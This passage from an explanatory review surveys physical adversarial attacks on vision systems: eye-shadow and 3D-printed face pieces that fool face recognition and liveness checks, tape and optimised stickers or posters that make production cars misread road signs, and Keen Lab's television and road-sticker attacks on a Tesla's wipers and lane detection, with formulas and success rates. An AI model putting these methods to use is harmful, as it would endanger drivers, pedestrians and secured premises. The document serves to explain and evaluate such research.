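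On image files, the success rate was 6 to 22 percent for one collection of photographs and 23 to 64 percent for another, depending on the model. Even without an attack, the thresholds accept 1 percent of pairs of different people as the same person, so 6 percent is a small gain. Patterned glasses succeeded less often in the same test, at 3 to 12 percent and 8 to 34 percent respectively.

For the physical test, 20 people of varied age and gender wore the eye shadow as a temporary tattoo, each with a randomly chosen target. Yin and colleagues submitted their photographs to the commercial services of Face++ and Microsoft. They plotted the success rate against the confidence threshold an operator might set, and the eye shadow did better than the hat sticker and the glasses on both services. They showed examples with the head turned but gave no success rate for each pose. Submitting photographs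 to such a service tests only the matching step, whereas a phone or a door lock may also check for a live person.

### Phones, access control and liveness checks

A liveness check, or anti-spoofing check, is meant to reject photographs, screens and masks. Some systems require the user to perform an action, while others run unnoticed, using the picture alone or adding depth and infrared cameras. A flat printed pattern has the wrong depth and often looks wrong in infrared.

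Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, therefore 3D-printed a coloured piece of face that the attacker wears over the eyes and nose. They did not optimise each of its thousands of surface points separately. They used a statistical face model in which the shape S and the colours T are average values plus weighted standard variations:

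$$S=\bar S+B_{id}\,\alpha+B_{exp}\,\beta,\qquad T=\bar T+B_{tex}\,\tau$$

Each column of the B matrices is one typical way faces differ in identity, expression or colouring, and α, β and τ contain 224 weights in total. Any moderate choice of weights gives a plausible face. In a test on image files, with patterns computed on ArcFace, this method impersonated the target on one commercial service in 87 percent of 400 pairs. Moving the surface points directly succeeded in 75 percent, and a flat pattern optimised over many views in 36 percent.

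The optimiser starts from the victim's own face, fitted to the attacker's pose. In a similar test with another model as the substitute, attacks that started this way succeeded 85 percent of the time on the commercial service, compared with 42 percent when the optimiser started from the attacker's face. So much of the effect may come from wearing something that resembles the victim's eyes and nose. The physical tests didn't include a plain 3D print of the victim's face for comparison, so they don't show how much the adversarial optimisation added.

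Yang and colleagues tested impersonation with printed pieces for 50 pairs of attacker and victim. They computed each piece from a photograph taken by a fixed camera in natural light. On three commercial recognition services, the average similarity score rose from 8–24 percent to 75–84 percent. Four silent liveness services each accepted 41 to 48 of the 50 attackers as live people.

They also tested two phones with depth cameras and two access control systems with depth and infrared cameras, but did not say which result came from which product. The first device matched 33 of the 50 attackers to their victims, but its liveness check stopped 10 of those, so it accepted 23. The other three devices accepted 6, 7 and 3 attackers out of 10. With so few pairs, the differences between these three could easily be due to chance.

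An attacker may well get another try after a rejection, so a 46 percent success rate is high for an attack on a lock. However, Yang and colleagues tested only silent liveness checks, which don't ask the user to perform an action. Their results apply to software from 2023 or earlier, and a manufacturer can change both the recognition model and the liveness check in an update.

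## Sign attacks tested on cars that people can buy, 2019 to 2026

Until 2019, researchers tested altered signs only on research models. A production car is a harder target because its maker keeps the model's weights and scores secret. Usually the only visible output is a dashboard symbol, which appears once per sign and may depend on many video frames. In some cars, cruise control also uses the speed limit the camera reads.

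### Speed-limit signs on a test track

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, claim the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system. They worked at Harman, a supplier of car electronics, and started from the method of Sitawarin and colleagues. They drew new random views at every step of the optimisation instead of reusing a fixed set. They also kept the perturbation grey, because a coloured blotch would stand out among black digits on a white background. For this they added a penalty:

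$$L_{gs}=\frac{1}{2HW}\Big(\lVert \varepsilon_R-\varepsilon_G\rVert_2+\lVert \varepsilon_R-\varepsilon_B\rVert_2\Big)$$

H and W are the height and width of the picture, and the three ε terms are the changes to its red, green and blue values. A grey change alters all three equally, so its penalty is zero. The altered signs looked worn or bleached by the sun.

Morgulis and colleagues expected fewer than 5 percent of their designs to fool an unknown system, so finding a few that worked would have meant printing hundreds of full-sized signs. Instead, they displayed about 1,500 designs on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles, and gave the photographs to a classifier not used to make the designs. They kept the roughly 100 designs that fooled this classifier in more than 90 percent of the views in which it read the unaltered sign correctly, then chose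 some of these by hand for printing.

They then drove a car around a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour, past a mixture of altered and ordinary signs. At each altered sign, the car's sign recognition gave the correct limit, gave the attacker's limit, ignored the sign, or froze for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues counted the attacker's limit and the freezes as successes. By that count, around 40 percent of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

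The 40 percent is a share of signs, not of drives, and these signs had already passed a strict selection. An attacker needs only one good sign and can screen designs in the same way, so the selection doesn't make the threat less real. But the result is weak evidence of how often an unscreened design would work. The count also includes both wrong speed limits and crashes of the recognition software, which may have different causes. Morgulis and colleagues did not name the car or its camera, so no manufacturer had to respond.

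### Tape on a sign and a 2016 Tesla

In 2020, the computer security company McAfee published a similar test and named the cars, a Tesla Model S and a Model X from 2016. Both had a Mobileye camera system with an EyeQ3 chip. The team first made stickers that caused its own classifier to misread a 35 mph sign. The stickers worked almost immediately when the team tested them with the Teslas, which displayed a limit of 85 mph.

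The team then removed stickers to find out how many the attack needed, and found that a single short strip of black tape on the 3 was enough to make the display show 85. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not notice the change. No optimiser had designed the tape, and it made the 3 look somewhat more like an 8. The test therefore shows that this camera read digits poorly, but it is weak evidence that optimised patterns carry over from research models to cars. The earlier sticker result is better evidence of that.

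The wrong limit also affected the car's speed. On Teslas with the necessary software, a driver could double-tap a lever to set the cruise control to the limit the camera had read. When the tester did this after passing the taped sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. According to McAfee, the tester braked well before the car reached that speed. The 50 mph increase reported in MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* is the difference between the two limits. The effect seemed to occur only the first time the driver engaged the cruise control.

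McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in autumn 2019. It reports that both companies were interested and grateful but had no plans to fix the existing system. The camera that the tape fooled was already out of date but still in use in many cars. Mobileye said that its newer cameras dealt with such cases. McAfee tried a 2020 car with the latest Mobileye camera and could not fool it, although it calls this testing very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, and its newest models did not appear to read speed-limit signs at the time.

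### Four cars on a parking roof

Tests of one car, or of two with the same camera, can't show how common the weakness is. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They listed five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but didn't reveal which four they tested or which result belonged to which car. Car 1 recognised only stop signs, car 2 recognised stop signs and speed limits, and cars 3 and 4 recognised only speed limits.

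Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that hide a sign and had already worked on models they weren't optimised against: the detector version of RP₂, Zhao and colleagues' stickers, and the attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which had reported success on one unnamed car. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt attacks did about as well as the published ones, or better, on the original models. The team then optimised each attack against two substitute models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign.

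They set up the printed signs on an empty parking roof on sunny afternoons and drove towards each one three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. No map could have contained these signs, so the cars had to rely on their cameras. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed-limit sign on passing it, because that is when the driver needs the information. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

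The table shows how many of the three runs succeeded. The published rate is the success rate the original researchers reported on models they had not attacked directly.

| Attack | Substitute model | Published rate | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Cars 2, 3 and 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | YOLOv5 | 18.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 on each |
| RP₂ | Faster R-CNN | 18.9% | 0 | 3 | 0 on each |
| Zhao | YOLOv5 | 46.1% | 0 | 3 | 0 on each |
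| Zhao | Faster R-CNN | 46.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 on each |
| *Fooling the Eyes* | YOLOv5 | 89.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 on each |
| *Fooling the Eyes* | Faster R-CNN | 89.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 on each |

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent for the published rates. The published rates also did not predict which attack would work, since the attack with the highest published rate failed on every car.

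Three runs are too few to establish the success rate of a single combination. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs in one of eight tests. The 84 failed runs together are much stronger evidence, because if each had a 5 percent chance of success, all 84 would fail only about 1 percent of the time. The team did not compare the successful attacks on car 2 with ordinary stickers, but car 2 recognised the other four stickered stop signs every time, so covering part of the sign was not enough on its own.

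It is unclear why car 2 was so vulnerable. Wang and colleagues suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, which would make a sign easier to hide, or that it used an older recognition model. They reported the result to the manufacturer. They also estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. "At least" is hard to justify, because the figure counts all sales of the five candidate brands, including one they did not test, and assumes that every car model of a brand behaves like the one tested.

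### Cars that remember a sign

To find out why so few attacks worked, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, then removed the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove past where the sign had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still responded to the sign after a minute. Car 2 displayed the stop symbol until it passed the spot, and all three cars displayed the speed limit after passing it.

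Ordinary tracking software also bridges gaps between detections, but typically for no more than about three seconds. These cars stored a sign's type and position until they had passed that position, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. It is useful in normal driving because a lorry can block the view of a sign the car has already read.

A car's memory for signs makes it harder for an attacker to hide a sign and easier to create a false one. A hiding attack has to work whenever the car could detect the sign, whereas a false sign has to fool the car only once. Suppose that a car records 20 independent frames as it approaches and stores a sign after a single detection. A sticker that hides a stop sign in 90 percent of frames has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, of hiding it in all 20. A poster that passes for a stop sign in only 10 percent of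 frames has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, of fooling the car at least once. Under the majority vote that Lu and colleagues proposed in 2017, the sticker would almost always work and the poster almost never would.

Consecutive real frames are correlated because they show nearly the same view. If the 20 frames formed four groups of five that always succeeded or failed together, the sticker would work in 66 percent of approaches and the poster in 34 percent. If all 20 frames were perfectly correlated, the rates would again be 90 and 10 percent. The size of the effect therefore depends on how many separate chances the car has to detect the sign.

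Wang and colleagues estimate that number from the car's speed. If the car detects an unaltered sign from a distance d, drives at speed v and needs to see the sign for a time t to store it, it has d/(vt) chances. The researchers measure the attack's success rate, as a share of frames, in each of n equal stretches of the approach. Their metrics for a hidden sign (SysHA) and a false sign (SysAA) are

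$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f^{\,i}_{HA}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}},\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f^{\,i}_{AA}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

where the two f terms are the success rates of the hiding and appearing attacks in stretch i. The exponent is the number of chances that fall within each stretch.

RP₂, tested against the detector it was made for, hid the sign in 41.8, 10.0, 23.8, 65.4, 99.9 and 100 percent of frames over six 5-metre stretches, from the nearest to the farthest (25 to 30 metres), an average of 56.8 percent. A car that drives at 10 metres per second and needs half a second to store a sign has one chance to do so in each stretch, so the exponent is 1. Multiplying the six rates gives a 0.65 percent chance that the sign stays hidden for the whole approach. Even perfect hiding beyond 20 metres helps little if the detector finds the sign in 90 percent of frames between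 5 and 10 metres.

The table shows averages over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second. The last two columns are averages over six detectors that the attacker did not know.

| Hiding attack | Frames, attacked model | SysHA, attacked model | Frames, other models | SysHA, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
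| *Fooling the Eyes* | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Accounting for memory lowers the success rate of hiding attacks but raises that of false signs. Counted in frames, Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack was about three times as successful as their false stop sign against the model they attacked. With memory included, the false sign succeeded in 87.6 percent of approaches and the hiding attack in 45.1 percent. Against other models, the figures were 64.2 and 12.4 percent. Some refinements also add little once memory is included. Zhao and colleagues' nested design raised the success of a false sign from under 70 to over 80 percent of frames, but only from 98.2 to 100 percent of approaches.

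These are calculations on research detectors, and they treat the chances as independent, which makes hiding look harder and false signs look easier than they probably are. The roof tests only partly support them. Car 1 showed no memory of a sign after 20 seconds or more, yet it resisted all six altered stop signs. Car 2 had a memory, and two of the six fooled it. Memory therefore cannot explain car 1's results, and the patterns probably failed to carry over from the substitute models. The low speed also helped the cars with a memory. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so it has six times as many chances to detect the sign at the lower speed, and hiding a sign may be easier at normal speeds than these tests suggest.

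For misread signs, such as a 35 that becomes an 85, the effect of memory depends on which reading the car is designed to keep. If a later reading replaces the stored one, the attack has to work when the car is close to the sign. If the first reading stays, the attack has to work from far away. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule their cars follow.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

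A missing symbol does not necessarily lead to an accident. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), an earlier study from the same group, examined whether attacks that hide a stop sign make a simulated self-driving car run through it. None of the established attacks it tested did. An attack has to keep the sign hidden until the car is too close to stop in time.

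The 2023 study found that earlier attacks ignored how the car moves and brakes, and were developed on an unrealistic mix of sign sizes. A sign that is 19 pixels wide at 40 metres grows to 150 pixels at 5 metres, but at a steady speed it is less than 33 pixels wide for half of that approach. An attacker who samples sizes evenly between 19 and 150 pixels would use such small signs only about 11 percent of the time. Correcting both faults raised the rate at which the simulated car ran the stop sign by around 70 percentage points. The study did not test this attack on a production car.

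The REAP benchmark (2022) simulates patches more realistically than most simulations, which paste a pattern onto a sign in a very simplified way. It contains more than 14,000 signs in real street photographs, each with its measured perspective and lighting, so that software can insert a patch as it would appear on that sign. Patches were less effective on REAP than earlier work had suggested, and success in simpler simulations did not predict success on REAP. The benchmark uses image files, so it does not test the effects of printing, the car's own camera or any memory of earlier frames.

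### Stickers, edges and generated pictures, 2025

Several newer sign attacks aim to be more practical or less conspicuous, but few of their designers have tested them on a car. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) looks for black and white stickers that cause a misreading when placed in the same position on any sign, so an attacker would not have to design a pattern for each one. The tests used software to add the stickers to street signs in Google Street View images.

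In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confine the pattern to a thin band along the edge of the sign, leaving the digits or arrow uncovered. Their optimiser matches the band to the sign's colour and texture. They printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone and cropped the photographs. The prints fooled the network they were made for in 78.3 percent of photographs and three other networks in 43 to 52 percent.

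The conditions were much easier than on a road. The phone was at most 1.5 metres from the sign and 15 degrees from face-on. If the printed sign filled the width of the page, the longest distance was equivalent to viewing a 75-centimetre sign from about 5 metres, when a car has almost reached it. Even within this short range, the attacks succeeded less often as distance increased. Ji and colleagues also chose to print the designs that had carried over best between networks, and they didn't test any cars.

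A third approach, by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, did reach production cars. It uses an image generator to make a picture that a car takes for a sign but that people take for graffiti or an advertisement. The attacker writes a description of the picture, and the optimiser steers the generator to minimise

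$$L=\Big(1-\cos\big(E_i(X),E_t(\rho)\big)\Big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max(0,\;T-c_j)^2$$

X is the picture, and ρ is the part of the description that differs from a real sign, such as a painted ghost in place of the word "STOP". E_i and E_t compute embeddings of the picture and the text, so the first term keeps the picture close to its description. The second term is zero once the detector's score for the chosen sign, c_j, reaches the threshold T in each of the k boxes that best cover the picture. The constant λ balances the two terms.

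The method exploits a difference in how people and detectors recognise signs. When Ma and colleagues removed the text from a generated stop sign, only 19 percent of people still recognised it, but the detector did in 82 percent of pictures. Removing the shape or the colour affected the detector more. In a survey of 121 people, 21 percent took the finished pictures for a real sign, compared with 90 percent for an actual one. The disguise was far from perfect, since only 41 percent thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life.

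In the road tests, the team drove two unnamed production cars past posters 60 centimetres wide, placed either in front of the car or to the side, ten times in each arrangement. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and another a "children crossing" sign. The cars displayed the false sign in 97 percent of passes. Between passes, the team drove each car away and made sure its memory was clear, so one detection could not count several times.

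This rate is much higher than the 6.67 percent on the parking roof. Memory may account for part of the difference, since the roof attacks were meant to hide signs and these posters only had to make one appear. The posters also transferred unusually well between research detectors, even without memory. Ma and colleagues did not show the cars similar pictures made without the adversarial optimisation, so a car that accepts almost any round sign with a red border would have produced the same result. In simulation, pictures made without the detector term succeeded less than 1 percent of the time.

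The team counted an attack as successful when the symbol appeared on the car's screen, and tested braking only in a simulator. A false stop sign made the simulated car stop in all ten runs, while patterns from two earlier methods never did. The simulated car recognised the older pattern of Zhao and colleagues only at close range, too late to react.

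## The Tesla rain classifier, 2019

An altered road sign fills only a small part of a camera's picture, and the attacker can leave the rest alone. In March 2019, Tencent Keen Security Lab published tests on a Tesla Model S that included a target not confined to one part of the picture. The team tried to make the automatic wipers start on a dry windscreen.

### A camera in place of a rain sensor

Automatic wipers traditionally rely on an optical sensor at the windscreen. When enough drops hit the glass, less light reflects back to the sensor and the wipers start. Tesla left this sensor out to save money, according to its former head of AI, Andrej Karpathy, quoted by InsideEVs. Raindrops are visible in a picture, so Tesla expected its cameras to detect rain instead.

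The test car used a fisheye camera with a 120-degree view through the windscreen. Its images went to a neural network that handled only the wipers, while most of the car's other vision tasks shared one large network. The wiper network produced a score between 0 and 1. A controller used this score, the driver's sensitivity setting and other conditions to choose a wiper speed.

Tesla's software calls this network a rain classifier, but its score estimates whether there is water on the glass rather than the weather. The score should be high in a car wash on a sunny day, and low under a bridge during a downpour if the wipers have just cleared the glass. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Auto Wipers* explains that the camera sees only the small area of glass in front of it, so the rest of the windscreen can fill with drops before the wipers start. The camera's whole view passes through that area, so a drop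 can appear anywhere in the picture.

### Fifty candidates at a time

The team began with a digital attack, feeding altered pictures directly to the network in its own test car and reading the scores. An attacker would not need this access to another car to show it a finished pattern.

The team had to treat the network as a black box. Tesla had converted the network's calculations to 8-bit integers and compiled some layers in a proprietary format, so the team could not calculate gradients. The team tried estimating them from the scores and training a substitute network, but both approaches need many queries, and each query to the car took at least a second. For a picture of 1,280 by 960 pixels, estimating a single gradient by changing one pixel at a time would take about 1.2 million queries, or at least 14 days. Practical methods sample only some of the pixels, but the team still found them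 too slow.

It then used particle swarm optimisation, which needs no gradient. The swarm consisted of 50 random noise patterns the size of the picture, with every value below 1,000, or about 3 percent of the largest value that the 16-bit format can store. In each round, the network scored the original picture with each pattern added to it. Every pattern then moved towards a combination of the best version it had reached so far and the best that any of the 50 had reached. In the method's usual form, the update is

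$$v_i \leftarrow w\,v_i + c_1 r_1\,(p_i - x_i) + c_2 r_2\,(g - x_i), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + v_i$$

Here x_i is one pattern, p_i is its best version, g is the best pattern in the whole swarm, and v_i is the step. The weight w sets how much of the previous step carries over, c₁ and c₂ set how strongly x_i is pulled toward p_i and g, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a pixel has the value 200 in x_i, 300 in p_i and 600 in g. If there was no previous step and c₁r₁ and c₂r₂ are both 0.5, the pixel's value rises by 50 plus 200, to 450. One round for the whole swarm takes at least 50 seconds, so 20 rounds would take about 17 minutes.

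In the published example, the search raised one picture's score from 0.0113 to 0.8204. The team gives 0.25 as an example threshold for success. A person could hardly tell the original and altered pictures apart, but when the team fed the altered one to the car, the wipers started and ran very fast.

The report gives no scores for ordinary noise of the same strength. But it describes the score as starting very low and rising over several rounds, which suggests the random patterns at the start had little effect.

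### From every pixel to a television

The digital pattern changed values across the whole image, which nobody can do to a real street. The team argued that earlier physical attacks on road signs and "face attributes" concerned only "the area where the object stands", whereas to fool the wipers it had to consider everything outside the car that the fisheye camera could see.

This is the distinction between object attacks and whole-scene attacks, although the passage describes the earlier work loosely. It refers to all of these as attacks on object detection, but the best-known stop-sign stickers fooled classifiers that were given a cropped image of the sign. It also cites no study of faces, and the physical attacks on faces published by then had targeted identity rather than attributes.

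The team's first fallback was to confine the noise to a patch, similar in form to one Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017. The score was lower than with noise across the whole picture but still passed the threshold, so an attacker did not need to change every pixel, at least in an image file. The report does not give the patch's size or score. The team could not make the patch as a physical object because its shape and brightness were too difficult to reproduce. Adding a penalty to limit the number of changed points did not work well enough either.

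The team then gave up on transferring a finished digital pattern and ran the search in front of the car. An electronic display showed a picture, the car's camera recorded it, the network scored the recording, and the search used that score to choose the next picture. The recordings already included the effects of the lens, the light and the colour errors, which expectation over transformation has to simulate. The disadvantage is that the pattern only has to work in the arrangement used for the search, so it might fail if the car rolled forward two metres. The report does not mention any variation in position.

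The team first tried displaying salt-and-pepper noise, a scatter of black and white pixels, in both grey and colour versions. The score hardly rose. The team suspected that the camera's resolution was too low to capture such fine detail, which is plausible. If the lens spread its 120 degrees evenly over 1,280 pixels, a television 1.2 metres wide and 2 metres from the camera would be about 356 pixels wide in the picture. Each camera pixel would then average about 29 pixels of a full-HD screen, turning most of the speckle into grey.

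Worley noise worked much better. To make it, a program scatters points p_i over the picture and gives each position q a brightness that depends on its distance to the nearest point, in the simplest version

$$W(q)=\min_i \lVert q-p_i\rVert$$

The result is a pattern of rounded cells, dark in the middle and lighter towards their borders. The cells can be much larger than a pixel, so the camera's averaging does not erase them. The team's tentative explanation is that the network mainly responds to texture.

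Another possibility is that the cells simply look like drops on glass. The team notes that Worley noise can imitate water, among other textures. A 2019 Electrek article says that the team showed the camera "images of water", but the report describes computer-generated noise. The report does not include an unoptimised Worley pattern, which would have been a useful comparison. If such a pattern had also started the wipers, the search would have added little, and the result would resemble the strip of tape that made a 3 look like an 8. The failure of the speckle does show that a bright screen was not enough on its own.

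Showing the final picture on a television had the same effect on the car as sprinkling water on the windscreen. The report does not give the number of attempts, the success rate, the score the picture reached, or the television's size and distance. It describes no test with a moving car. The result shows that the attack can work, but not how reliably.

The team suggested that an attacker could put a display at the roadside or on the back of a car in front, since many taxis in China show advertisements in the rear window. Distance would make this much harder. On the same assumption about the lens, a television 1.2 metres wide covers about 6 percent of the picture from 2 metres away but only 0.25 percent from 10 metres, which is less than the 0.4 percent covered by the stop sign in the street picture. The team tried only to switch the wipers on. Keeping them off in heavy rain would be more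 dangerous, but an attacker would have to hide real drops all over the picture.

### Stickers on the road

The same report describes two attacks on the car's lane detection, for which the team could work on a small area. The lane software turns a camera picture into a map of 640 by 416 values, each showing how likely a lane line is at that place. The team found the part of the picture that matched a given line on the map, then changed only the line and the area around it, because it reasoned that most other pixels do not matter for finding a lane.

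Making a lane line disappear was difficult. Strong noise on the left line removed it from the map, but fainter noise changed almost nothing. Patches on a real road also removed the line from the car's display, but the team thought a driver would easily notice them. The team concluded that the lane detection was robust against this attack, possibly because Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

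Creating a false lane was much easier. Three tiny squares in a picture were enough for the software to report a lane with high confidence. The team then put a few small stickers on the ground at a junction, and the car, steering itself, followed them into the oncoming lane.

The 2019 report gives few measurements for this test either, but Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, supply some for the same car model and software version. Several of them worked at Keen. They rated each candidate marking x by

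$$S(x)=\frac{V_{lane}(x)}{V_{perturb}(x)}$$

The numerator sums the software's confidence over all pixels of the false lane, and the denominator sums the brightness the marking adds to the picture. The score is therefore high when a faint marking makes the software detect a lane with high confidence. Jing and colleagues compared five search methods, and particle swarm optimisation found the highest scores. It found a working marking for each of five camera pictures, but the scores ranged from 108 to 579 and were highest on clean ground.

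In physical tests, Jing and colleagues recorded 60 frames as they drove towards the stickers, from 15 metres away to 3 metres. With a suitable marking, the software detected the false lane over most of that distance, in both bright and dark surroundings. In one drive, averaging more than 40 km/h, the car steered 5.1 metres off course into the oncoming lane. They describe only one such drive and do not say how many they attempted.

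Unlike the digital wiper pattern, these markings could be copied directly from the computer onto the road. Jing and colleagues let the search vary only what a person can control when laying strips on the ground, such as their length and position, and used the camera's geometry to calculate where each strip would appear in the picture. The wiper search had varied every pixel. The wiper attack may therefore have failed to transfer partly because of how the team represented the pattern, and not only because the network processed the whole view. Both successful attacks made the system detect something that wasn't there. The comparison would be fairer if someone had tried to hide rain as well as a lane.

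### Tesla's reply

In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its own summary, Tesla said the team had placed the television "directly in front of the windshield", the only published indication of the distance. According to Tesla, drivers would not face this situation in the real world and it was not a safety or security issue. The company added that the automatic setting was still in beta and that drivers could control the wipers manually. The Register (2019) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote "Solid work by Keen, as usual".

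Tesla's assessment seems fair for what the team demonstrated. Wipers that run on dry glass are mostly a nuisance, and Tesla's did this without an attacker. Karpathy said the network had initially mistaken tunnels and smudges on the windscreen for rain, and that Tesla had to label many examples to correct this. In its reply, Tesla did not address the displays on roads and taxis that the team suggested, but the team had not tested them.

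The lane attack is more serious. Tesla called it unrealistic because a driver can override the steering at any time and should always be ready to. Jing and colleagues object that the car needs only 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 metres sideways, while a driver needs 1.2 to 1.35 seconds to react to something unexpected. The 0.918 seconds is probably too low. To move that far in that time, a car that starts out driving straight would need a sideways acceleration of at least 12 metres per second squared, which is more than the acceleration due to gravity and more than ordinary tyres can usually provide. The figure matches a car that is already travelling at 30 degrees to the road when the timing starts. A driver would therefore have somewhat longer to react, though perhaps not long enough if another car were approaching. Tesla confirmed to Jing and colleagues that the attack could change the car's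 behaviour but did not mention any plan to fix it.

### The wipers since 2019

Tesla has changed the wiper system several times, so the 2019 result does not show how a current car would respond. The team attacked a network that scored pictures from one camera. According to InsideEVs, Musk apologised in 2023 for the wipers' poor performance and said that their network was among the last to move from single frames from one camera to video from all around the car. A television in front of the windscreen would supply a smaller share of such a network's input, because the side and rear cameras would still show a dry street. Tesla has not made public how much weight the newer network gives those cameras.

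Complaints about the automatic wipers continued. Electrek's *Tesla is updating its notoriously bad auto wipers ‘soon’* (2024) described a system that still relied on cameras alone, and a software update that year let drivers raise the sensitivity by hand.

A more fundamental change came in 2026, when Tesla added information that doesn't come from a camera. Its patent application, *Wiper Friction Estimation for Autowiper Performance Improvement* (2026), describes how a car can estimate the friction between the blade and the glass from the electrical power that the wiper motor uses. In simplified form,

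$$P_{friction} = P_{electric} - \frac{dE}{dt} - P_{losses}$$

where E is the blade's kinetic and potential energy and the losses include air resistance at speed. The system averages the result over part of the wipe, for example the middle two thirds, where the blade's speed changes little. Water, ice or dirt can change the friction by a factor of more than three compared with dry glass. The application proposes using the estimate to confirm what the other sensors report as wet, or to suppress a false report.

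A picture on a television cannot change the friction on the glass, so this check should make Keen's attack less effective. But the car can measure friction only while the blade is moving, so a misleading picture might still cause the first wipe. Phonandroid's *Tesla règle enfin le défaut qui agaçait ses conducteurs* (2026) reproduces a post of 10 April 2026 in which Yun-Ta Tsai, a Tesla engineer, wrote that the company had "already implemented it to all fleet". Tesla North was less certain, in *Tesla “Solves” Auto Wipers* (2026), that the change covered every version of the hardware. Neither article gives error rates from before and after the change, and nobody seems to have published an attempt to repeat the television test on a newer car.

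In the *Wipers and Washers* section of the Model Y manual, Tesla still describes the automatic wiper setting as a beta feature and recommends that drivers who are uncertain about it operate the wipers manually. A driver can switch the wipers to manual while the car is driving itself, but they return to automatic the next time the driver turns self-driving on.

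## Why controlling a whole view differs from controlling an object

Keen's team blamed its trouble with the wipers on the size of the area involved, because rain can appear anywhere in the picture. The team did not test this explanation, which combines several obstacles. Someone attacking a whole scene usually controls only a small share of the evidence, and no single print can cover surfaces at many different distances. The pattern has to stay in view while the camera moves, and people are likely to notice anything big enough to fill the view. Experiments with patches have weakened all of these arguments, some more than others.

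### How much of the picture a screen fills

A simple model shows how quickly a screen loses its share of the view. Take a screen 1.2 metres wide and 0.7 metres high, facing a camera whose view is 120 degrees wide and 90 degrees high. Assume an equidistant lens, which gives every degree of the view the same number of pixels. Something of width w at distance d then spans an angle of

$$\theta = 2\arctan\frac{w}{2d}$$

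From 2 metres away, the screen spans 33.4 degrees horizontally and 19.9 degrees vertically. It fills 28 percent of the picture's width and 22 percent of its height, or about 6 percent of its area. From 10 metres, it spans only 6.9 by 4.0 degrees and fills 0.25 percent of the area. A screen at that distance would have to be 6 metres wide and 3.5 metres high to fill 6 percent. From half a metre, the original screen fills about 65 percent. Depending on its distance, Keen's television may have filled anything from a few percent of the picture to most of it.

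What a share of 6 percent is worth depends on how the network combines evidence from different places. Many classifiers end in a coarse grid of cells, often 7 by 7, and average the cells' outputs to get a score for each label. For a second simple model, suppose that a weather classifier averages 49 cells, each of which depends only on its own part of the picture. On a dry day, every cell votes 1 for "dry", and the classifier outputs "rain" if the average falls below zero. An attacker who controls k cells then has to make each of them vote against "dry" with a strength of more than

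$$\frac{49-k}{k}$$

An attacker who controls one cell has to outvote the other 48, so that cell needs a vote 48 times as strong as a normal one. Three cells, or 6 percent of the picture, each need a vote just over 15 times as strong as normal. With 20 cells, the required strength drops to 1.45 times normal. Someone who covers a cropped stop sign with a poster controls all 49 cells and needs no unusually strong votes.

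### Why a few cells can outvote the rest

Ordinary networks don't limit how strong a single cell's vote can be. Each layer multiplies nearby values by weights and adds the products. The most common activation function, ReLU, then replaces negative sums with zero but passes on positive ones unchanged, however large they are. If every vote were capped at 1, an attacker would need to control more than half of the picture, and the argument from area would be decisive.

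Pixel values have a maximum, which limits a cell's output. But training only ensures that normal pictures produce useful outputs, and an optimiser can search for a pattern that fits the weights of successive layers far better than anything in a normal picture. If each of ten layers responded 1.5 times as strongly to the pattern as to ordinary texture, and nothing else in the network interfered, the final response would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times the normal one, enough for one cell to outweigh 48 normal ones.

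In a real network, the cells also overlap, because each cell's receptive field, the part of the picture that can influence it, is usually much larger than one forty-ninth of the picture. If a patch under one cell controlled the eight cells around it as well, each of the nine would need a strength of only about 4.4. Some defences therefore limit how much any one cell can contribute.

### One sticker for any picture

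The best-known demonstration comes from Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*. They wanted a sticker that would make a classifier output a chosen label whatever else was in the picture. Their method extends expectation over transformation:

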